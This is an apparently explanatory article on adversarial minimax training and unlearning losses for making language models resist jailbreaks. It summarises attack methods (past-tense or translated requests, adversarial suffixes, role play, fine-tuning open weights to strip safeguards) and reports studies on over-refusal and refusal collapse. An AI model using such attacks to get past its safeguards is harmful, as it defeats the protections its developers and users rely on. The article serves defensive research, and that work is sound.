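# Adversarial minimax training for language-model safety, and why its objective is hard to specify

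## What minimax training asks of a language model

Adversarial minimax training is a method for training a machine-learning model to withstand deliberate attack. An algorithm searches for the input or alteration that makes the model fail worst, the trainers adjust the model to do better against it, and the search starts again. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers in the 2010s and later applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots. For language models, the aim is to make the model as useful as possible on legitimate requests while minimizing its harmful output against the strongest adversary the trainers can simulate.

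That aim is hard to turn into a formula. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *On Weaponization-Resistant Large Language Models with Prospect Theoretic Alignment* that a minimax loss seems the intuitive solution, but that a "symmetrical optimization function" for specific risks is hard to define and minimax training is often unstable. Training moves a model towards whatever the formula rewards, so a formula that doesn't capture the aim can produce a model that refuses everybody, or one that is safe only against the attacks its trainers thought of.

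### Probabilities, losses and jailbreaks

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), with the vocabulary cut down to four words, the token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, the computer draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. After "all", the probability of "the" is 0.77, so the probability of "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

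The probability a model gives to a text is a product of hundreds of small numbers, which is unwieldy, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. Trainers try to lower a number called the loss. For language models, this is usually the cross-entropy, which is the log-likelihood with its sign changed. It is 0.82 if the next word in the training text is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". Trainers then use gradient descent to calculate which direction of change in each of the model's parameters (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, also called its weights) would lower the loss, and to move each parameter slightly in that direction.

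Jurafsky and Martin divide training into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning uses the same loss on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people choose the better of two responses, and training makes responses of that kind more likely. In their textbook's example, one answer to a question about how to embezzle money declines because embezzling is a felony, and the other begins to explain fake expense reports. Fine-tuning is the general name for further training on additional data after the initial training.

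Alignment makes a refusal very likely for one wording of the embezzlement question, but the other answer keeps some probability, and a different wording changes the probabilities. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to produce output its developers trained it to withhold. It can be as simple as translating the request into a language with little training data or putting it in the past tense, two examples mentioned in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026). To measure how often jailbreaks work, researchers run many attempts and pass the results to a judge, a model or classifier that decides whether each output is harmful, compliant or a refusal. The attack success rate is the share of attempts whose output the judge labels harmful. The opposite failure, over-refusal, is refusing a legitimate request because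 it resembles a harmful one.

Some attackers need no clever prompt at all. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and fine-tune them until the safeguards are gone, which researchers on such models call tampering. (The word has another sense in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use it for secret interference with a system's development, such as a hidden backdoor.)

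### The objective for image classifiers

In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues put adversarial training for image classifiers into a single formula. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, restate it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

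Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is a change to the pixels, and $T(x)$ is the set of changes the adversary may make. The classifier $f_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss, usually the cross-entropy. The maximum is the inner problem, in which the adversary searches for the change that makes the loss largest. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over the dataset, and the minimum over $\theta$ is the outer problem, in which the model is updated to reduce that average. A minimax objective is any training goal in which the model minimises a loss that an adversary simultaneously maximises.

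Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph of a cat, a loss of 0.11. A typical limit, which Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite as an example in *Position*, lets the adversary change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. In the inner step, an algorithm computes how changing each pixel would affect the loss, shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this perhaps ten times. Suppose the resulting photograph looks much the same to a person, but the classifier now gives "cat" a probability of only 0.20, a loss of 1.61. In the outer step, the algorithm keeps the altered photograph fixed and adjusts the classifier's parameters, raising the probability of "cat" to about 0.25. With the new parameters, a different alteration may raise the loss more, so the next round begins with a new search.

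Ten nudges find a bad case, but not necessarily the worst one. The outer step therefore trains the model against whatever the search found, and a weak search can produce a model that resists only weak attacks. Rando and colleagues consider robustness largely unsolved even in this narrow setting, where the label and the limit are clear.

### What changes when the output is text

Minimax training teaches an image classifier to keep the label "cat" when a few pixels of a cat photograph change, but a language model asked about embezzlement has no single right answer to keep. It could refuse flatly or explain why the plan is a bad idea. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) therefore counts any response as a success unless it gives real help with the harmful request. It sets $h(x,y)=1$ if the response $y$ gives such help with the request $x$, and $h(x,y)=0$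 otherwise. Someone still has to decide when $h$ is 1, and Rando and colleagues stress that "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched the response for fixed strings of text, and later ones mostly asked another language model to judge it.

Language models also lack the small, agreed set of input changes used in image research. Rando and colleagues explain that image researchers needed this limit because the correct label depends on the picture. If an adversary replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is right. Harmful instructions are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so there is no comparable reason to keep the prompt close to an original. Attackers use role play, persuasion, gibberish suffixes and very long inputs. However, some prompts produce harmful text without revealing an interesting weakness, such as one that supplies a harmful passage and asks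 the model to repeat it.

What remains is a demand on the output, whatever the prompt. In slightly simpler notation than Akhondzadeh and colleagues use, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} \Pr\nolimits_\theta\big(h(x,y)=1 \mid x'\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ now holds only harmful requests and $A(x)$ is the set of prompts the adversary can build from request $x$. The innermost part is the probability that the model, given the altered prompt $x'$, writes a response $y$ that complies with the original request. Suppose the model complies 1% of the time with the plain request, 30% with a past-tense version and 60% when the adversary adds a suffix. The inner maximum is 60%, and a training step that brings the plain figure down to zero leaves the objective exactly where it was.

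Practice departs from this formula at both levels. The inner search cannot change a word slightly, as it can a pixel, because even the closest other token may mean something unrelated. And $h$ jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient descent has no slope to follow directly. The common substitute is to fine-tune the model to give a prescribed refusal in reply to the attacked prompt, which reintroduces a fixed label for convenience, although the task has none. Xhonneux and colleagues used the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that", for every harmful request in their training data.

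### The general safety objective

There is an easy way to score perfectly on the last formula, which is to refuse everything. Mazeika and colleagues, who built an early adversarial training method for language models, needed an extra loss on ordinary conversations to keep their model from doing so, as Xhonneux and colleagues report. The full objective has to credit usefulness as well. In words, it is worst-case harm minus a weight times benign performance, and the trainers want that quantity as low as possible. In symbols, simplified from the version of Cheng and colleagues,

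$$\min_{\theta}\Big[\max_{A}\, H(\theta,A)\;-\;\lambda\,B(\theta)\Big].$$

$H(\theta,A)$ is the harm the model produces under attack $A$, $B(\theta)$ is its performance on legitimate requests, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. Cheng and colleagues place $B$ inside the maximum, which is equivalent because $B$ does not depend on the attack. $B$ is subtracted because it is a score, where higher is better. If trainers measure performance on legitimate requests with a loss instead, they must add it.

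An invented example shows how much depends on $\lambda$. The last three columns give the value of the objective for three models, and training favours the lowest value in each column.

| Model | Worst-case harm | Benign performance | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.41 | −0.35 | **−4.15** |
| Careful | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.04 | **−0.60** | −3.80 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |

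The useless model scores best when benign performance has a low weight, and the model that complies with 60% of the worst attacks scores best when the weight is high. Cheng and colleagues add two thresholds, a maximum for harm and a minimum for benign performance. A minimum would exclude the useless model at any weight, but someone has to choose that minimum.

Training with this objective requires four decisions. Trainers must choose the harmful term, the part of the formula that penalises harmful output, which could be the true probability of compliance or a stand-in that gradient descent can use. They must also decide which requests and outputs to label harmful and which to label benign. Finally, they must set the weight $\lambda$ and specify an adversary, including exactly what it can do.

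The benign term, which rewards good answers to legitimate requests, also takes more than one form. In one of their two methods, Xhonneux and colleagues add the cross-entropy on a set of ordinary conversations. Hu and colleagues use a KL penalty, which penalizes the trained model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, a frozen copy made before adversarial training. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over outputs the reference model would give, of the logarithm of the ratio of the reference model's probability to the trained model's. It is zero when the models agree, and 0.51 if the reference model gives two continuations probabilities of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Such a penalty preserves the starting model's behavior, good or bad. A benign term also doesn't guarantee that over-refusal goes away; Akhondzadeh and colleagues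 include one and still find an increase in needless refusals.

As for the adversary, it can act in three places.

- **On the prompt.** It rewrites the request or adds to it, as an ordinary user could.
- **On the activations,** the numbers the network computes on its way from input to output. Xhonneux and colleagues perturb the earliest of these, the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for each token. Embeddings vary continuously, so the nudging method from image classifiers works again. Nobody typing into a chat window can do this. It serves mainly as a cheap training substitute for prompt attacks, and in their experiments much of the resulting robustness did carry over to real prompts.
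- **On the weights.** It fine-tunes the model itself, which is the case Cheng and colleagues have in mind.

An adversary who can edit the weights can also write any prompt, so Rando and colleagues call this attacker strictly more powerful than one who can only change inputs. They add that the space of weight edits often has a thousand times as many dimensions as the space of inputs, which makes it harder for evaluators to be sure they have found the worst case.

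### Four meanings of "symmetric"

Cheng and colleagues do not define "symmetrical" where they raise their objection, and discussions of adversarial training use the idea in at least four senses. These senses are independent, so an objective can be symmetric in one but not in another.

**Mirror-image terms.** The harmful term may be the benign term with its sign reversed: training raises the log-likelihood of good text and lowers that of bad text by the same formula. The loss that Xhonneux and colleagues adapt from Mazeika and colleagues has this shape. For a harmful request $x$ under attack $\delta$, with refusal $y$ and harmful answer $\hat{y}$, the model minimises

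$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta),$$

plus the ordinary cross-entropy on benign conversations. They call the two parts shown the "toward" and "away" losses. Apart from the sign, and the text it applies to, the away loss is identical to the other two.

One option is to count a harmful answer and a needless refusal equally by setting $\lambda=1$, but the effect of this choice depends on the units. Suppose harm is a probability and benign performance is the log-likelihood of a 200-token answer. Harm can shift the objective by at most 1, while an average change of one unit per token in the log-likelihood shifts it by 200. Harm then has almost no effect on the objective, despite the equal weights.

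Minimax training treats the attacker (the simulated adversary) and the defender (the model being made safe) as players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a general-sum game, it need not be. Trainers usually hope to reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that exact opposition is a mistake even for image classifiers when trainers replace the error they care about with cross-entropy.

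Robey and colleagues give an example with ten classes and two attacks. The first attack leaves the correct class barely ahead, with a probability of 0.11 against about 0.10 for each of the others, so the classifier is still right but its cross-entropy loss is 2.21. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51, so the classifier is wrong but its loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy therefore picks the attack that fails. They conclude that the defender can keep minimising the cross-entropy, because it is an upper bound on the error, but the attacker should maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one. Language-model training also often gives the attacker and defender objectives that are not exact opposites, with little comment. In the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes one particular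 harmful answer more likely, while the defender's loss also includes the log-likelihood of the refusal, which the attacker does not try to lower.

The same network may write the attacks and respond to them, so that the two players share every parameter. This design choice does not determine the payoffs, since the game can be zero-sum or general-sum whether the players share one network or use two.

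The mirror-image sense of "symmetrical" seems to fit the objection best. Cheng and colleagues say it is difficult to build a symmetrical function "for specific risks or preferences", which is more about what the two terms contain than about who is playing. Their remedy, a value function borrowed from prospect theory, treats benign and malicious text as desirable and undesirable outcomes within one scheme. Their worry about instability is separate, because they link it to attacks that adapt over time, and it would remain even if the two terms were perfectly satisfactory.

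## Why penalising harmful text is not the reverse of rewarding helpful text

The mirror-image objective rewards helpful text by raising its log-probability and penalises harmful text by lowering it. Log-probability has a maximum of 0, reached when the probability is 1, but it has no minimum, because it falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches 0. Training can therefore keep improving the objective by making a harmful answer less likely, however unlikely it already is.

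### A push that never fades

Suppose a model has a single harmful output to avoid and produces it with probability

$$p=\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The number $z$, called a logit, is the raw score the network computes before converting it into a probability. It can take any value, and $z=0$ gives $p=0.5$. Gradient descent moves $z$ in proportion to the slope of the loss, which here comes from

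$$\frac{d\log p}{dz}=1-p.$$

If the output were a good answer, training would increase $z$ with a gradient of size $1-p$. Flipping the sign to penalise the output decreases $z$ with a gradient of the same size.

| Probability $p$ | Force in either direction, $1-p$ | Value of the flipped penalty, $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.30 |
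| 0.001 | 0.999 | −6.91 |

Rewarding an output raises its probability $p$, and the force on its logit $z$ shrinks towards 0 as $p$ approaches 1, whereas penalising an output lowers $p$, and the force approaches 1 and stays there. At $p=0.001$ a harmful output is almost gone, yet the force pushing it down is about twice as strong as at $p=0.5$. If one unit of training is the time a force of 1 takes to move $z$ by 1, then 100 units of penalty starting from $p=0.5$ bring $z$ to about −99 and $p$ to about $10^{-43}$.

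When the probability $p$ of a harmful response is already small, reducing it further adds almost no safety, but the objective still rewards it. Cutting $p$ from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the probability of harm by 45 percentage points, and cutting it from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers it by 0.09 of a point, but $\log p$ falls by 2.30 both times. Adding a term for the loss on ordinary conversations doesn't solve this by itself, because a large enough fall in $\log p$ outweighs any finite rise in that loss.

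A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens rather than between two outcomes, but the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is still $1-p$. All the logits depend on the same parameters, so training that never stops lowering the probability of one answer also keeps changing everything else the model writes.

### Collapse in unlearning experiments

Most of the evidence comes from unlearning, in which researchers try to remove particular information from a trained model and leave the rest intact. The simplest method, gradient ascent, flips the sign of the usual training loss, so that training raises the cross-entropy on a "forget set" of unwanted text. Researchers have also used it for safety. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 method by Zhao and colleagues that applies gradient ascent to harmful questions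 and their answers.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark built from the biographies of 200 invented authors. They tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat, which had already learned about all 200, forget some of them. They compared the result statistically with a model that had never seen those authors, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. With 1% of the authors to forget, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then got drastically worse. With 5% or 10%, it never reached the threshold. The model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

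Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, saw the same thing with a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and 100 questions on niche history such as the Cod Wars. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every rewording of the question. Gradient ascent cut the share of facts the model could still produce from 76% to 0%, but it also cut accuracy on related questions, which the model was supposed to keep answering, from 60.1% to 0%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores about 25, fell from 59.6 to 23.4.

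Singh and colleagues also tried adding an ordinary loss on the text to be kept, as the benign term. Accuracy on the related questions recovered to 46.8%, and MMLU to 57.5. However, when a judge compared the model's general answers with the original model's, its win rate was only 0.22, where 0.5 means equally good. Much of the damage came from the model repeating single tokens. A multiple-choice test barely detects that kind of failure, so a good MMLU score after this sort of training is weak evidence that the model still works.

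Gradient ascent was usually justified as a way to undo the training that taught the model the text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, rejects this argument because the result of training a large model depends on the path it took, and a few steps of gradient ascent from the final weights don't retrace that path. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) attributes gradient ascent's excessive effect to "inverse confidence". If $p$ is the probability the model gives the text, the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ multiplied by $1/p$, which grows as the text becomes less likely. In the paper's measurements, the harm to performance on other data followed the same trend as the forgetting and was similar in size.

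By contrast, the probability of a harmful output, which is what training is meant to reduce, has slope $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and only 0.001 at $p=0.001$. Training follows this slope on average if the bad examples are sampled from the model itself, because an output the model almost never produces is almost never penalised. The runaway push appears when the bad examples come from a fixed dataset, as they often do in safety training.

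Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, built a method on this observation for reinforcement learning, where a reward score decides which outputs training should encourage. They weight each bad example by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it, capped at 1. Good examples keep their full weight however unlikely they are. They chose this asymmetry because, in their analysis, any fixed minimum weight on bad examples eventually ruins the model, and remedies such as early stopping or a KL penalty work by partly ignoring those examples. On grade-school mathematics with Llama 3 8B, simply flipping the sign for bad examples made the model substantially worse as it moved away from the data, while their method kept improving it. They didn't test the method on harmful requests.

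### A mirror image with a floor

There is a version of the penalty that does stop. Instead of lowering the log-likelihood of the bad output, it raises the log-likelihood of anything else:

$$-\log(1-p),\qquad \text{with slope } p.$$

The force is now 0.5 at $p=0.5$, 0.1 at $p=0.1$ and 0.001 at $p=0.001$, and the loss can't go below zero. After the same 100 units of training, $p$ is about 0.01 instead of $10^{-43}$. For a single yes-or-no event, this loss is arguably the true reverse of ordinary training, because it rewards the event not happening in the same way that ordinary training rewards it happening.

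Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced this loss for language models in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), though they used it to reduce dull repetition. When their baseline model always chose the likeliest next word or word fragment (token), 43% of the word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Penalising words that had already appeared, while still rewarding the correct next word, made the output less repetitive.

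Harmful answers are harder to treat this way because they are long. If a harmful answer has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the model is very likely to write something similar, but the exact answer has probability $p = 0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. A penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ on the whole answer then gives each token's logit a gradient of only about 0.000003 in magnitude, so it has almost no effect on the model.

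Applying the penalty to each token separately restores the force to 0.9 per token. (Despite its name, the "sequence-level" version by Welleck and colleagues also penalises individual tokens, in text the model has generated.) But the penalty then falls on individual words, and no single word in an embezzlement guide is at fault. In an answer that explains how to submit fake invoices, "the", "to" and "invoices" are all harmless. Worse, the force equals the token's probability, so it is greatest where the model is most certain, which tends to be on grammatical words. If "fake" has probability 0.3 and "the" has 0.95, "the" receives about three times the force. This matters less for repetition, because a repeated word is itself the fault.

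Both versions also penalise only the wording in the dataset. If 20 of the 100 words each have one acceptable substitute, the same instructions can be written in $2^{20}$ ways, more than a million. Lowering the probability of one wording usually lowers that of similar ones somewhat, since the network uses the same parameters for all of them. How far this effect extends has to be measured, and unlearning results are not encouraging even when only the question is reworded. When Singh and colleagues asked each question in 15 wordings and counted it as known if any answer was correct, measured knowledge after unlearning was up to 43% higher than when they asked once.

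### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities sum to 1, so whatever training takes from one output must go to others. Neither penalty specifies which.

An invented example shows what can happen. After a harmful request, a model starts its reply with "Sure" (probability 0.60), "First" (0.25), "Here" (0.10) or "Sorry" (0.05). The dataset contains a harmful answer that begins with "Here", so training lowers the log-likelihood of "Here". One step of size 1 lowers that token's logit by 0.9 and raises every other logit by that token's own probability. The new probabilities are:

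| First token | Before | After penalising "Here" |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.725 |
| First | 0.25 | 0.213 |
| Here | 0.10 | 0.027 |
| Sorry | 0.05 | 0.035 |

The penalised token has lost most of its probability, but the probability of "Sure" has risen by more than that loss, and a refusal is now less likely than before. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It helps if the most likely alternative is a refusal, but makes the model more dangerous if that alternative is another harmful answer.

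One might expect that also naming a preferred answer would settle the matter. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference alignment, does name one. It takes a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ to the same prompt $x$, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

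where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. If the preferred one falls from 0.85 to 0.01 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.0001, the gap has widened and the loss has improved, although nearly all the probability has gone somewhere else.

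Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They produced it by training OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". In the worst case, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In their explanation, the training step moves the model's internal state along the difference between the lists of numbers that represent the two words. When the words mean nearly the same thing, most of what the lists share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with saying no.

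The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had a model write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals, so the training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out test prompts. The training didn't reward helpfulness, so a trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

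Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses the model represented most differently prevented the fall, as did adding a log-likelihood reward for the preferred response. Filtering raised refusal rates more. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to score as less similar than pairs with two responses of the same type. This is fairly good news for adversarial training, which usually pairs a refusal with a harmful answer.

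It is unclear how far the squeezing account applies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated the effects of the reward and the penalty at many points during training. Training with a penalty alone steered the model steadily towards its eventual answers. In DPO, the reward accounted for most of the steering on prompts like those in training. On related but unfamiliar prompts, the penalty at first steered the model away from its final answers, and towards them only later. A one-step calculation like the one above describes a real hazard, but it can't predict where a long run with several loss terms will end up.

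### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed a repair that removes the preferred response from DPO and keeps the rest. Write $r=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability of a bad answer relative to its probability before training. The Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) loss is the average over the forget set of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right).$$

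It cannot go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight,

$$W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}},$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it used to be. Measuring against the starting model also avoids the length problem of the unlikelihood loss, since $r$ begins at 1 however improbable the exact answer is. But the choice of $\beta$ then matters a great deal, as the weights show.

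| Relative probability $r$ | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| 0.0000077 | 0.000015 | 0.47 |

The last row shows a 100-token answer after the probability of each token falls from 0.9 to 0.8. With $\beta=1$, training has nearly stopped, although the harmful text is still the most likely continuation at every step. With $\beta=0.1$, it continues. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the method approaches gradient ascent, so the user has to find a value that keeps the penalty from fading too soon but still lets it weaken as the harmful text becomes less likely.

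For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift away linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. NPO therefore slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. On TOFU, NPO with an added loss on the retained text was the only method that made the model forget 10% of the authors meaningfully while largely preserving its usefulness. It also worked for 50% and 90% when the researchers raised the weight on the retained text to 5 and 12, respectively.

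The resulting model answers questions about authors it was trained to forget fluently but with wrong facts. That is roughly the behaviour we want for privacy. It is less clearly desirable when someone asks how to build a weapon, and a judge might well score a confident but faulty recipe as harmful.

There is little direct evidence on jailbreaks, and what exists is discouraging. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that a version of NPO without safe examples did not work well on the jailbreak benchmarks, even after much tuning. The researchers had tried NPO because it did well in another study, and they left it out of their results.

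### Training towards a refusal

The alternative is to drop the "away" loss and keep only the "toward" loss. For a harmful request $x$ and a chosen safe reply $\tilde y$, that is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x).$$

This is ordinary cross-entropy, so the loss has a lower bound and its gradient shrinks as the model learns. It also specifies which text should gain probability. In the example with four opening words, one step of size 1 towards "Sorry" raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.17 and lowers that of "Sure" from 0.60 to 0.44. "First" and "Here" each gain one or two percentage points, but the total probability of the harmful openings falls from 0.95 to 0.83.

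The drawback is that the loss affects harmful text only indirectly. If the refusal always begins at the first word, training teaches the model little about what to do once an attacker has got it past that word. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* describes several attempts to extend refusals beyond the start of an answer, including Decoupled Refusal Training, which teaches a model to switch to a safe reply at any point. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) warns that training only on refusals can overfit a model to that style of response. It argues for replies that fit the specific request, because someone who can edit the model's internal state may be able to remove a single refusal pattern.

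Singh and colleagues found another problem in the first few training steps. If the model gives probability $q$ to the next token of the refusal, the absolute values of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits sum to $2(1-q)$, which is close to its maximum of 2 when a refusal is unlikely. The loss that protects ordinary answers compares the model with its starting copy, so its gradient is zero at the start. The model therefore takes large steps towards refusing before this second loss can counteract them, and in their experiments the model's general quality never recovered.

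They replaced both losses with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

It gives the same value if $P$ and $Q$ change places, and it never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. One copy measures the distance from the model's reply to a fixed refusal, "No idea", and the other measures the distance from its ordinary answers to those of the reference model. The push towards the refusal is now

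$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q},$$

which at $q=0.001$ is 0.007, compared with 2.00 for cross-entropy. The two terms grow together instead of one running ahead.

This loss is symmetrical, which bears on the objection by Cheng and colleagues that a symmetrical function is hard to define. Both terms are bounded and have the same form, and the loss works because both pull towards a target. Unlike the mirror-image loss, it has no term that pushes away from harmful text, so it is symmetrical in a different sense.

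### How the losses compare

Singh and colleagues tested the main candidates on their history questions with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, with Phi-3 Mini. "Still known" is the share of targeted facts that the model revealed under at least one wording. DPO here trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer, as *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) also describes.

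| Loss | History: still known | History: related facts kept | History: win rate | RWKU: still known | RWKU: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.0% | 60.1% | 0.50 | 78.6% | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 | 2.3% | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain loss | 2.0% | 46.8% | 0.22 | 22.1% | 0.42 |
| NPO | 6.0% | 44.8% | 0.27 | 50.4% | 0.48 |
| DPO | 32.0% | 54.3% | 0.42 | 42.0% | 0.20 |
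| KL divergence to a refusal | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0.36 | – | – |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0% | 56.0% | 0.48 | 6.1% | 0.52 |

The Jensen–Shannon loss does best on nearly every measure, though the comparison comes from the paper that proposed it. Plain training on refusals, which the paper tested only on RWKU, left 74.8% of the facts recoverable, perhaps partly because the unlearning data there consists of paragraphs and the test consists of questions. NPO causes much more forgetting in one setting than in the other, and so does DPO to a lesser degree, so neither ranks consistently.

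*OpenUnlearning* (2025) gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU and combined scores for forgetting, privacy and usefulness. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored highest at 0.53. NPO and cross-entropy towards "I don't know" both scored 0.15, and gradient ascent with a retain loss scored 0.009. The order changes a lot with the scoring scheme, and low privacy scores reduce some of these totals. The privacy score penalises a model that forgets so much that the unlearning can be detected, but this hardly matters for withholding weapons advice. Gradient ascent with a retain loss scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.79 for usefulness, compared with 0.52 and 0.99 for NPO, 0.32 and 1.00 for SimNPO, and 0.08 and 0.93 for the "I don't know" loss.

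Most of these experiments remove facts from small models and then test the models with questions. Resisting an adversary who is trying to draw out a harmful answer is a harder test, and a model may refuse reliably without having forgotten anything. The results are therefore better evidence about which losses badly damage a model than about which ones prevent jailbreaks.

### Penalising a chosen set of words

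If a penalty on one wording leaves the others alone, trainers can penalise a whole set at once. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs*, put such a set into a minimax objective. Let $K$ be the harmful tokens and $p_k$ the probability of token $k$. They look for a small change $\delta$ to the weights $\theta$ that solves

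$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{x}\;\Big[-\log\sum_{k\in K}p_k(x;\theta+\delta)\Big].$$

The inner minimum finds the prompt $x$ that makes harmful tokens most likely, and the outer maximum makes them as unlikely as possible for that prompt. Because the probabilities are added before taking the logarithm, shifting probability from "bomb" to "explosive" doesn't improve the objective when both are in $K$. But the objective is still the sign-flipped logarithm, so it grows without limit as the sum approaches zero, and only the cap $\varepsilon$ on the size of the weight change constrains it.

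Minimising a second loss, $-\log\sum_{k\in S}p_k$, raises the total probability of a set $S$ of safety phrases such as "I cannot". Rezkellah and Dakhmouche write that both losses barely improved on the unprotected model. A third method, which doesn't use probabilities, did better. It makes the smallest weight change that keeps the network's internal activations at least a set distance from those of forbidden concepts. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it cut the attack success rate from 11% to 0% for Llama-3.1 8B and from 30% to 5.9% for Mistral 7B. On Rezkellah and Dakhmouche's own dataset, it cut Mistral's rate from 90% to 36.5%.

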